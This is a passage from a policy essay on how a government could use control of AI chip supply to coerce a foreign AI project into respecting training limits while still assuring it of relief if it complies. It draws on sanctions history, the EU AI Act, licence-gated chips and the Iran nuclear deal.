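| Quadruples | 12 months | 25% | 46% |

Doubling is a cautious assumption. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and that OpenAI's quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Growth may be slowing somewhat, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that quarterly sales of computing power have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. This figure covers only new chips, but if the pace held, the total stock would eventually grow at the same rate.

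If a project stops growing for three months and then resumes at its old rate, it reaches every later size three months late, whether it was doubling or quadrupling each year. Faster growth makes the gap in size look larger but doesn't lengthen the delay. A training run that fits on the existing chips may not be delayed.

Switching off chips is far more drastic than stopping deliveries. A three-month suspension of cloud accounts would leave a project that rents all its chips with none of its normal computing, while a delivery stop of the same length would leave it with 84 to 92 per cent. The coercer can use a delivery stop as a fairly mild penalty, but not to halt a run in progress.

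*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* separates restrictions on training from restrictions on inference (running a finished model). As a middle course, a coercer could stop a project from training new models but still let it serve customers, provided that inspectors could tell training from inference. The project would keep its income, which it could still lose if the coercer restricted inference too.

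### Building a promise into the steps

A ladder can make compliance safer if each step follows only from a named act, if the climb halts when the project complies, and if the coercer says in advance where the ladder ends. An example for a limit on the size of training runs might look like this:

| Confirmed act | Restriction | What halts the climb |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an inspection | Deliveries may not exceed their recent monthly pace | Inspectors get in |
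| A run above the limit | No deliveries for three months | The run stops |
| A second run above the limit | No deliveries, and no cloud capacity for training | The second run stops |
| Continuing that run on other chips | No deliveries and no cloud access of any kind | The coercer goes no further |

At the highest step, the coercer also promises not to cut the project's electricity or withhold spare parts to enforce the training limit. At every step, the project can see what it has lost, what it would lose next and what would prevent that loss.

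The coercer has to give the project time to comply between steps. As with a second test, the disputed work must stop during that time, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in a 30-day wait.

Several proposals for controlling AI include graded penalties but give less detail on their limits. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest penalties that rise from chip quotas and refused licences to suspended export privileges and the loss of upstream suppliers. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to know the steps of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger one. But the highest step in their example includes threats to assets unrelated to AI, so a target could not be sure how much it might lose.

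Ordinary economic sanctions have the same weakness. A column in The Diplomat (2020) observed that economic ladders are so new that officials lack a good vocabulary for what comes next and where to stop. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019), a Washington think tank, urged officials to set out a credible route to removal for every sanctions listing.

Domestic regulators have more experience with graded penalties. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described an enforcement pyramid that rises from persuasion at the base through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and licence suspension to permanent loss of the licence at the tip. A regulator starts at the base, moves up if a firm keeps breaking the rules, and comes back down when the firm cooperates. The pyramid narrows because the regulator expects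 to settle most cases near the bottom.

Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator whose only penalty is to close a firm down is weak, because everyone knows it will rarely use so drastic a penalty. Smaller penalties make it more believable that a violation will bring some punishment. They need not make a complying firm feel less safe, because the regulator reduces the pressure when the firm cooperates. In the earlier formula, a pyramid of penalties can therefore raise p without raising q, and so ease the assurance dilemma.

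The comparison has limits, because a regulator usually wants the firm to survive, expects to deal with it for years, and answers to courts that both sides accept. A government threatening a rival country's AI project may have none of these advantages. It may also fear that a single forbidden run could be catastrophic, in which case starting with a warning letter would be too risky. The government should then name the acts that lead straight to a high step, so that a sudden jump doesn't look like a broken promise.

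The psychologist Charles Osgood approached the problem from the other direction in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), asking how two hostile powers could reduce tension when neither trusted the other enough to sign an agreement. He proposed that one side announce a small conciliatory step, carry it out on schedule without waiting for a promise in return, and invite the other to respond. If it did, the next step could be larger. The initiator would keep enough strength throughout to defend itself if the other side took advantage.

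President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did the same. The Soviet Union responded favourably, and the two countries and Britain signed a partial test ban in August. This is encouraging, but the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments only months earlier, so Kennedy's announcement may be only part of the reason they reached an agreement.

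Osgood's method could help during the pauses in a supply ladder. When a project says it has stopped a forbidden run, the coercer could release one delayed shipment on a date announced in advance, before inspectors have finished checking. This would give an honest project early evidence that stopping brings relief, and if the project was lying, the coercer would lose one shipment but still control the rest.

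### The case for sudden pressure

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a history of sanctions first published in 1985, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott instead advised governments to impose sanctions quickly and at full strength. They argued that slow pressure gives a target time to find other suppliers and lets its government rally people against a foreign threat.

Stockpiling can remove most of the effect of a short step. Suppose a fleet normally doubles each year, and the coercer gives three months' notice of a three-month delivery stop. If the project buys chips at twice its usual rate until the stop begins, it will finish the stop with 97 per cent of the fleet it would otherwise have had, compared with 84 per cent without the extra purchases. The same purchases help much less against a twelve-month stop, after which the project would have 58 per cent instead of 50.

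Few projects could double their purchases while chips are scarce, but a state might still build a reserve by taking chips from other users at home. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a determined government could redirect a lot of capacity. The longer the steps take, the more of that capacity the government can reach. In the earlier example of a believable threat and promise, the threat stopped working once w, the project's chance of escaping the cutoff, passed two-thirds. Restricting supply too slowly could push w past that point by itself.

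An opinion article in The Hill makes a similar case by comparing sanctions policy to the Vietnam War. It argues that the United States escalated step by step in Vietnam, which increased its losses and reduced the benefit, and that sanctions policy is repeating the mistake. But the article blames this mistake on the lack of a clearly defined aim. That is a reason to name the act that would trigger each restriction, and little reason to reject stepwise restrictions that do so.

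The main argument against a sudden total cut is that it leaves the coercer with nothing more to threaten. In the same example, p is 0.9, q is 0.1, w is 0.3 and the project would gain 20 by going ahead. The left side of the formula is 0.53 times whatever the project still has to lose, so the project complies only if more than about 38 remains at stake. If its supply was worth 100 and the coercer has taken away 30, the project still has 70 at stake, which is enough for it to comply. After a total cut, it has nothing left to lose and may as well use its installed chips for the forbidden run. A promise to restore supply could give it a new reason to stop, but only if it believed the party that had just cut it off.

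The historical record does not settle the dispute. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* judged about a third of its cases at least partly successful. Governments often tighten sanctions slowly when they care less about the outcome or cannot persuade their allies, and under those conditions sanctions would tend to fail however quickly they were imposed. Sudden measures have failed too. In January 1980, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Carter restricted American grain sales to the Soviet Union, which bought grain from Argentina and other countries instead. Hufbauer and Jung (2020), in *What's new in economic sanctions?*, recall that Ronald Reagan criticised the restrictions and that his secretary of state, George Shultz, deplored "light switch diplomacy".

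Russia has also found other markets and sources of imports through partnerships with China, North Korea and Iran, although recent sanctions have severely affected its aviation and AI, according to *Between Power and Promise*, from the University of California's IGCC. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Time to Recalibrate US Sanctions for Human Rights* criticizes Western leaders for imposing targeted sanctions all together when they were supposed to match the severity of each offence. It argues that this caused the greatest economic pain but achieved very little politically. These are broad judgements by critics of particular policies, but they give reason to doubt that fast, severe sanctions usually succeed.

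A coercer can resolve much of the disagreement by choosing the speed and size of each cut separately. It can publish the full schedule of cuts months in advance and still impose each one on the day inspectors confirm a violation. Acting that quickly deprives the violator of time to prepare for that cut, and keeping the cut small leaves it with most of its supply still to protect. The coercer can also limit stockpiling by holding deliveries to their normal pace for as long as the schedule is in force. An honest project would lose only the chance to build an unusual reserve, although one about to expand quickly might reasonably object.

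CNAS's *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026), which studies 20 cases of American economic pressure, comes close to this compromise. It treats adaptation by the target as inevitable, but it also warns against pressure that hardens the target's resolve. A government planning to cut off AI chips should therefore expect the project to find some substitutes under any timetable, and it needs the steps to work before the project has replaced what it lost.

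### Violations too small to punish

Salami slicing, or advancing in steps too small to draw a penalty, can defeat a ladder of restrictions as well as a single red line. Suppose the coercer overlooks any increase of less than 10 per cent and measures each new run against the largest one it has tolerated. A project that starts at the original limit and increases the size of its runs by 9 per cent every quarter will be 41 per cent above that limit after a year, without incurring a penalty.

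The coercer can prevent this by always measuring from the original limit and keeping a running total of small breaches. A very light first penalty also helps, because a government might well delay one shipment over a 9 per cent breach that it would ignore if its only option were to cut off all supply.

Delaying penalties is dangerous because the project may keep what it learns. Barnett classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A project that found a better training method through a series of runs slightly over the limit would still have that method after accepting the penalty and returning to the limit. Penalties for small breaches therefore have to come early enough to stop the work before it succeeds.

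### Tightening that looks endless

A coercer can also undermine stepwise restrictions by tightening supply too often. Suppose a complying project thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the coercer has already decided on a full cutoff. It thinks such a coercer has a 60 per cent chance of tightening supply in any given quarter, and that an honest coercer has a 10 per cent chance of doing so by mistake. After one unprovoked restriction, the project should put the chance of a planned cutoff at 60 per cent, and after a second, at 90 per cent. In the earlier example the project stopped complying once q passed 0.43, so a single unexplained restriction would be enough to end its compliance.

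The numbers are invented, but the reasoning explains why the named acts are important. If the project has broken the limit, even an honest coercer would impose the next step, so the restriction is little evidence of a hidden plan. The same restriction is alarming when the project has complied, because it suggests that the coercer does have such a plan.

Some restrictions tighten without any new decision. A fixed ceiling on the performance of exported chips becomes more restrictive each time better chips reach the coercer's own developers. CNAS recommends that officials continuously adjust pressure as the target's behaviour, markets and geopolitics change. This is sensible for a government seeking the most leverage, but if a project's supply shrinks because of events in some other market, the project has no way to prevent the next reduction.

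American controls on AI could easily give this impression. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how they spread in stages from chips to model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and then to particular companies' models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects the chip controls to be "incrementally strengthened" for years to come, to keep advanced chips from spreading. The purpose of the controls may be denial, in which case they don't need a stopping point. But a government that wanted to use the same controls as a conditional threat would first have to convince its target that the tightening could end.

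Both problems arose before the freeze of 1941. In July 1940 the United States restricted exports of high-grade aviation fuel, so Japan bought fuel just below the restricted grade. In September, as Japanese troops entered northern Indochina, Washington banned exports of scrap iron and steel. Each measure was limited, and American officials hoped it would discourage further expansion without provoking a war. But they never told Japan where the restrictions would end, and Japanese leaders increasingly saw them as part of an effort to strangle the country. The gradual approach gave Japan time to prepare and little reason to believe that restraint would preserve its oil supply.

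## Restoring supply and guaranteeing that it stays restored

A government that has stopped a project's chip deliveries can usually resume them with one signature, and stop them again with another. Resuming them should be easy, because a project that gives in needs quick relief. But if stopping them again is just as easy, the project has gained only a short reprieve. Once deliveries resume, it should therefore be hard for the government to stop them again unless inspectors confirm a new violation.

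Suppose a government restores supply through a three-month permit, and each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of going through. Keeping the supply for two years takes seven renewals, and the chance that all of them succeed is 48 per cent. The project would then estimate q, the chance of a cutoff despite complying, at 0.52, which is above the 0.43 at which it stopped complying in the earlier example. A one-year permit needs only one renewal over the two years, so q falls to 0.1.

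Pauly expects promises of relief from sanctions to be harder to believe than promises not to use force, because sanctions continue until somebody acts to lift them. Between 2009 and 2019, the US Treasury's sanctions office added twice as many people, companies, ships and aircraft to its lists as it removed. Pauly also cites Andrew Miller's research on armed groups linked to people indicted by the International Criminal Court. These groups' attacks on civilians fell substantially after the indictments, but returned to their earlier level when the court did not lift the indictments. Armed groups differ greatly from AI developers, but the pattern suggests that a target may stop showing restraint if relief never comes.

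Threats are most reassuring when complying with them weakens them. In 2016 Turkey threatened to send Syrian refugees into Europe unless the European Union helped pay for their care. Once the money was being spent on housing refugees in Turkey, the threat lost much of its force. A chip supplier can do something similar by delivering a large batch early, because an export ban does not affect chips that the project has already installed. But those chips would also help the project survive a later, justified cutoff.

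### Legal and commercial devices

| Device | What brings supply back | What keeps it in place | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a licence instead of revoking it | One decision, since the licence still exists | Very little | The coercer can suspend it again |
| An expiry date on the restriction | The calendar | The coercer has to impose a new restriction | The project may simply wait |
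| Automatic restoration after a passed check | The inspectors' certificate | Another stop needs another violation | The coercer may delay the check |
| Chips or payments held by a third party | Release by the third party | The coercer no longer holds them | The third party may give in to pressure |
| Court review | A court order | The court can overrule the coercer | Slow, and often closed to foreigners |

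If the restriction has an expiry date, supply returns even if officials do nothing, whereas if the relief is a temporary waiver, doing nothing cuts the project off again. Pauly recommends time limits on sanctions partly because politicians then don't have to vote for something that looks like a reward to an adversary. But a fixed date alone gives the project no reason to stop early. A better rule would end the restriction as soon as the forbidden run stops, or after three months at the latest unless inspectors make a new finding.

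Automatic restoration needs a deadline for the inspectors, just as an appeal does. A contract could require deliveries to resume 14 days after the project asks for a check, unless inspectors have found a violation or the project has refused to let them in.

The agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis in January 1981 shows how a third party can help two governments make an exchange without either having to trust the other to act second. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England, held in the name of Algeria's central bank. When Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, the Bank of England released the money as agreed, much of it to repay Iran's debts.

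A later arrangement worked less well for Iran. In 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue was moved from South Korea to restricted accounts in Qatar for buying humanitarian goods. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, American and Qatari officials agreed that Iran would not get access to the money for the time being. Whoever holds the assets must be able to refuse the coercer, which a state that depends on the coercer for its defence may be unable to do.

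Chips are awkward to hold in escrow because they lose value as newer models come out. Money holds its value better, so a government could deposit a bond that goes to the project if an arbitrator finds that the government cut off supply wrongly. The project might not be able to buy replacement chips with the money in a tight market, but the bond would make a wrongful ban expensive for the government, which otherwise loses little by refusing licences.

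Courts can protect a domestic company fairly well, but American law excludes most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. Courts that have jurisdiction can be very slow. The European Union froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in 2001 because the United Nations had listed him as a supporter of terrorism. He won in the EU's courts in 2008 and 2010, but the United Nations did not remove him from its list until 2012. An AI project would need an interim order that kept its chips running while the court decided.

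### An assurance written into the EU's AI Act

European law already contains a broadly similar assurance, although it covers market access, not compute supply. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to meet its legal obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission makes such a request.

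Article 93(3) lets the Commission make a provider's commitments binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". This provision applies to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and the provider has to offer its commitments during the dialogue. The company must then legally do what it offered, but it also has a formal decision that its offer was enough, which an informal promise from an official would not give it.

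*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to the way the Commission settles competition cases. According to a judgment on vLex, companies accept such settlements because they avoid a possible fine and a finding that they broke the law, even though they may concede more than the Commission could have imposed. An AI provider has a similar incentive, since the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

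The assurance has several gaps. The Commission "may" accept commitments, so a provider cannot demand a settlement by making a good offer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets procedural rules, also allows the Commission to reopen fine proceedings it has closed. The grounds it lists include broken commitments, misleading information, ineffective measures and a significant change in the model's systemic risks. Competition law, in the text reproduced by BAILII, has three grounds for reopening: a material change in the facts, a breach of the commitments, and incomplete or misleading information. The AI rules introduce their grounds with the word "including", which leaves room for others.

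An honest provider should worry most about the exception for a change in systemic risk, because researchers might discover a new danger in its model even if the provider has kept every commitment. The Commission has good reason to want this exception, since it could hardly promise to ignore such a discovery. In an emergency, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act.

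Other authorities might still act. Mondaq reports that in competition cases, a commitments decision does not certify that the conduct was lawful, so national courts can still examine it. Rivals have more trouble undoing a settlement, because the EU's General Court set a high bar for third-party challenges in *Morningstar v Commission*, according to PYMNTS. It is uncertain whether courts will treat AI commitments the same way, because the Commission's enforcement powers over these models date only from 2 August 2026, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes.

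A government that controls chips could copy the structure. Once a project accepted a training limit, the government would issue a decision closing the case and list every ground for reopening it. If it reopened the case, it would keep supplying chips until after a hearing. It could also promise to negotiate a new limit before withholding chips if the risks changed through no fault of the project.

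### Chips that run on a licence

Engineers have proposed building the restriction into the chip, so that the chip works only while its owner holds a valid licence. The most detailed design that Ansari reviews, by the researcher James Petrie, places thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. A licence gives each block an allowance, which the chip uses up as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts down its circuitry and the chip stops working properly. A new licence, signed with a secret cryptographic key, tops up the allowance.

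Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, which is under 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. If the blocks are spread out, an owner would have to defeat many of them to free the chip, though each one is physically exposed.

A milder version, called offline licensing, would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A cluster of 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000, too little for most frontier training but possibly enough to run a trained model for some customers. Part of the idea has a commercial precedent, since Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Al Ramiah and colleagues include offline licensing among the tools for a worldwide pause in AI training.

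Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would control how a chip is used as well as whether it runs. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a secure processor that monitors the instructions and data entering and leaving an AI chip. It could block a training run above an agreed size, or delay training until the model had passed a required safety test. The processor would run these checks locally, so the chip would not need to report its owner's work to a foreign government.

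The rules on these chips could also change. Ammann, who co-wrote the original flexHEG proposals, and Hastings-Woodhouse want authorised parties to be able to update the rules as understanding of AI risks improves, if a quorum approves each update. This is sensible for safety but weakens the assurance, because a project that accepts today's rules also accepts whatever the quorum may install later. Protecting some terms from updates would help. For instance, the hardware could reject any update that lowered the training limit before an agreed date.

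None of this is ready. Ansari says licence-controlled chips need further research and development, and cites an assessment that hardware-based remote enforcement is "highly speculative". He thinks the political objection to remote disablement is harder to overcome than the technical one, since many states would refuse to depend on chips that could be switched off from abroad.

### Stopping by default and running by default

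A licensed chip stops unless somebody acts. The alternative is a chip that runs until it receives a valid order to stop.

Stopping by default is much stronger for enforcement than relying on a stop order. An owner can block a stop order by disconnecting the chip from the network, but cannot create a signed licence, so a smuggled chip would eventually stop working wherever it was.

The same feature weakens the assurance, because a cyberattack, a lost key or a quarrel among the licensing officials would halt an honest project. Pauly describes a case in which a punishment went ahead despite an order to stop it. In May 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam unless it surrendered. He called off the raid during the negotiations, but the message reached the air base too late, and bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives on the city.

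The length of the licence determines how much risk each side bears. With a 90-day licence, the earlier cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a forbidden 29-day run before the licence ran out. A 14-day licence would stop the run about halfway, but an honest project would never have more than two weeks of guaranteed computing.

One way to solve this is to have the chips still stop when their licences expire, but make renewal automatic. The coercer could sign a year's worth of two-week licences in advance and leave them with a third party, which would release one every two weeks unless it received a confirmed finding of a violation. A compliant project would keep running even if the coercer changed its mind or did nothing, while a project found in violation could run for at most two more weeks, provided that it couldn't get at the stored licences.

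### The dispute over Nvidia's alleged backdoors

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to stay within American export limits, and the US government had just reversed a ban on it. The regulator cited calls from American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

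Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in switch would give hackers a weakness to exploit, and cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read private messages. Researchers found security flaws in it, and few people wanted it. Reber did not object to tools such as remote wiping on a phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

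The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Beijing had another motive for the accusation, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. News reports in August described officials discouraging firms from using the H20. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese officials believed. But it shows how little a customer needs to justify suspicion, since proposals for a control feature were enough to start a dispute over a chip whose maker denied it had one.

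A real licensing switch would give a foreign project much more reason to worry. Publishing the design, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse recommend, would let outsiders look for hidden functions, but it wouldn't prove that the factory had built the chips exactly to that design. If customers turned to other chips, the coercer would lose its leverage over them, including the ordinary leverage it had from selling chips without a switch.

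### Sharing control of the switch

A project might accept an off switch for its chips if its adversary could not use it alone. Ansari describes proposals in which a chip would run only if all or most of a chosen group of governments approved, or could be disabled only if several independent countries agreed. Nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

Suppose five independent keyholders can suspend a project's chips. Each has a 0.2 chance of being willing to suspend an honest project and a 0.9 chance of being willing to suspend a guilty one. If suspension takes three keys, the chance of a wrongful suspension is

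10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058, or about 5.8 per cent.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five keyholders are willing. Replacing 0.2 with 0.9 and 0.8 with 0.1 in the same sum gives a 99.1 per cent chance of suspending a guilty project.

| Keys needed, out of five | Wrongful suspension | Rightful suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 26.3% | Over 99.9% |
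| 3 | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 59.0% |

A single keyholder would suspend an honest project 20 per cent of the time and a guilty one 90 per cent of the time, so the three-key rule is more accurate in both cases. It avoids the assurance dilemma here because it makes both the threat and the promise more believable. Requiring all five keys would protect honest projects almost completely, but two in five guilty projects would escape suspension.

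Most of the benefit depends on the keyholders being independent. If two of them always follow the coercer, it controls three keys, and the chances return to 20 and 90 per cent. If three depend on the project's government and never vote against it, nobody can suspend a guilty project. Keyholders with no loyalty to either side can still make the same mistake if they read the same report. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a faulty inspection persuades all five, the risk of wrongful suspension rises from 5.8 to about 15 per cent.

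How often the keyholders vote also matters. If the chips stop by default and need three signatures every month, three refusals halt them. With the same 0.2 chance of a wrongful refusal, an honest project has a 51 per cent chance of losing its licence at least once in a year, assuming that each month's votes are independent. Voting only after a specific accusation would be much safer. The keyholders could also vote again after 30 days, with the suspension ending unless three of them still supported it. Keyholders who had been misled could then correct the mistake if somebody gave them new evidence.

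### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below weapons grade, and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. For the first ten years it would enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges. It also removed the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium, and accepted close inspection. Sanctions relief began in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps.

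The agreement made sanctions very easy to restore. The United States suspended its main sanctions on Iranian oil and banking through waivers, which the president had to keep renewing, and did not plan to ask Congress to repeal the underlying laws until 2023. At the United Nations, any participating country could complain of serious violations. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. This mechanism, called snapback, meant that Russia and China could not protect Iran from the UN sanctions if it cheated, but it also let one government restore them alone.

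Iran had no comparable protection if the United States broke its word. It could only stop observing the limits, as it had formally said it would if sanctions returned. The sanctions relief also disappointed Iran from the start, because many large foreign banks stayed away for fear of American penalties.

International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, but President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the agreement let the limits expire and did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. The European governments opposed the decision and set up a payment channel for trade with Iran, but it handled only one transaction before they closed it.

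Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in stages. It eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Pauly treats this as a natural experiment. When Iran made concessions between 2013 and 2015, its oil exports had fallen to just over one million barrels a day. They fell to that level again in 2018 and below half a million in 2020, but this time Iran expanded its nuclear programme. Without a believable assurance, greater economic pressure was followed by less compliance. The two periods are not fully comparable, because the Trump administration had also expanded its demands to a list of twelve, and Iran might have rejected those even with a perfect assurance.

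The Biden administration tried to revive the deal in 2021. According to Pauly, negotiators had settled most of the technical questions by the sixth round of talks, but Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again. A senior American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make".

New talks began in April 2025. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next planned round, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then restricted inspections. Inspectors estimated that it had held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before Israel's attack. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback but offered to delay it for six months if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The Security Council rejected proposals to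 keep or extend the relief, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China called this unlawful.

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began another campaign of strikes against Iran, and Iran struck back. In June, American officials announced a framework agreement, to be formally signed in Switzerland on 19 June, according to Raufoglu's *US Officials Disclose Details Of Framework Deal With Iran*. An official quoted in IANS's *Iran gets no sanctions relief until it complies* (2026) said that signing would bring no immediate relief and that benefits would follow verified compliance. In Iran Herald's *US-Iran peace talks*, officials also said relief would grow as Iran cooperated. But after the first day of talks, Washington waived its sanctions on Iranian oil for 60 days, according to Dominican Republic Post's *What the US and Iran agreed* (2026).

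By late summer Washington was tightening sanctions again. Libnanews' *Sanctions against Iran* reports that on 24 August and 8 September the Treasury suspended permissions covering some university and sports exchanges, personal money transfers and aviation safety. On 10 September the Treasury announced that it would normally refuse new licences. Because the sanctions rest on several laws and orders, removing one restriction can leave others in force. A project subject to several export controls would have the same difficulty.

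In November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that a deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz had to come before any nuclear agreement, and that nuclear talks would require trust. *Iran to Discuss Nuclear Deal With US After Reopening of Hormuz Strait* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes a lull in the fighting but no settlement. Trump wants an agreement with no end date, in case a future president is incompetent. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп має намір укласти з Іраном безстрокову угоду* ("Trump intends to conclude an open-ended deal with Iran") also quotes him as saying that he is not interested in regime change for now. Araghchi insists that the uranium enriched to 60 per cent will stay in Iran.

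Iranian leaders say this history proves that an American promise lasts only while the president who made it is in office, and that negotiating does not protect a country from attack. American and Israeli opponents of the 2015 deal say it proves that Iran used temporary limits to preserve a weapons option, and that only force and permanent dismantlement can remove that option. The deal's defenders reply that Iran observed the limits while it was getting sanctions relief and exceeded them after the United States withdrew. The European governments present the snapback as a lawful response to Iran's violations, while Russia and Iran see it as punishment by countries that had failed to deliver the promised trade.

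The order of events supports the defenders' account of Iran's conduct between 2016 and 2019, but it cannot show what Iran would have done when the limits expired. It is doubtful that force solved the problem, since the two governments were still arguing about the enriched uranium more than a year after the first bombing.

Iran's concessions were also partly reversible, because it had stored many of its centrifuges instead of destroying them. This reduced what it lost when the sanctions relief ended, and may have made the deal easier to accept in 2015. An AI project that switches off its reserve chips and puts them under seal, instead of scrapping them, would similarly lose less if its supply were cut off again.

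## Protecting a project that complies from being overtaken by rivals

Sealed reserve chips give an AI project some protection against a broken promise, but none against a competitor that keeps training. Even if the coercer keeps its word, another developer may overtake the project while it complies. A company could then lose customers and investors, and a state could face a stronger military rival.

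### The cost of falling behind

The earlier formula compared the punishment that a project avoids by complying with v, its gain from going ahead. Falling behind adds a second cost of complying. Let r be the added chance that a rival overtakes the project because it complied, and R the loss if that happens. The project now complies if

p(1−w)L − qL > v + rR.

In the first example, with a believable threat and promise, the left side was 53 and v was 20. Suppose stopping raises the chance that a rival overtakes the project by r = 0.5, and the project would lose 80 if overtaken. By complying, it would lose 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60, which is more than 53, so it races even though it believes both the threat and the promise. If the coercer also holds the rivals to the limit and r falls to 0.1, the project would lose 28 by complying, so it stops.

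| Situation | Left side | v + rR | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals free to race | 53 | 60 | Races |
| Rivals free to race, but no doubt about the coercer's promise (q = 0) | 63 | 60 | Complies |
| The same, with a loss of 100 from falling behind | 63 | 70 | Races |
| Rivals under the same limit | 53 | 28 | Complies |

A better promise of restraint can make up for only a little of this loss. Removing all doubt about the coercer adds 10 to the left side, while restraining the rivals subtracts 32 from the right side.

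r is largest in a close race, because a project far ahead can stop for a while and keep its lead, and one that is already losing has little left to lose. r also grows with the length of the stop. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, an American developer that stopped for four months could fall behind its American rivals well before a Chinese developer caught up.

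Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, make a similar estimate for countries. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

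A foreign project may fear the coercer's own companies more than any other rival. A government has more power over its own companies than over foreign ones, so it could lower r considerably by passing a law that held them to the same limit. If it exempts them, the project has good reason to think the threat is really meant to help those companies win.

### Three proposed treaties

Several proposals would use access to chips to restrain many developers at once. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge set out a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a package of commitments for the United States and its allies. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement, published in November 2025, for MIRI, which criticised the red line in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

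| | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts restraint | Frontier developers in member states, under national law | Frontier developers in member states, under national law | Everyone in member states, including the United States and China |
| Who checks | A new International AI Agency | A central body, fellow members, and the strongest members' intelligence services | A technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence |
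| What members get | Imports of the best AI chips | Chips, and a share of AI's benefits | Existing AI, supervised chips and possibly security guarantees |
| What outsiders face | No large purchases of the best chips until they comply | Limits on chips, cloud access and model weights | No AI chips or chipmaking machines, then sanctions and possibly sabotage or force |

Belfield models his proposal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept international safeguards. Chip-producing states would likewise sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that the new agency had found compliant. Those countries would regulate their own frontier developers, who might at first have to report large training runs and later get approval for them. A country found noncompliant could comply later and ask the members to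 reconsider.

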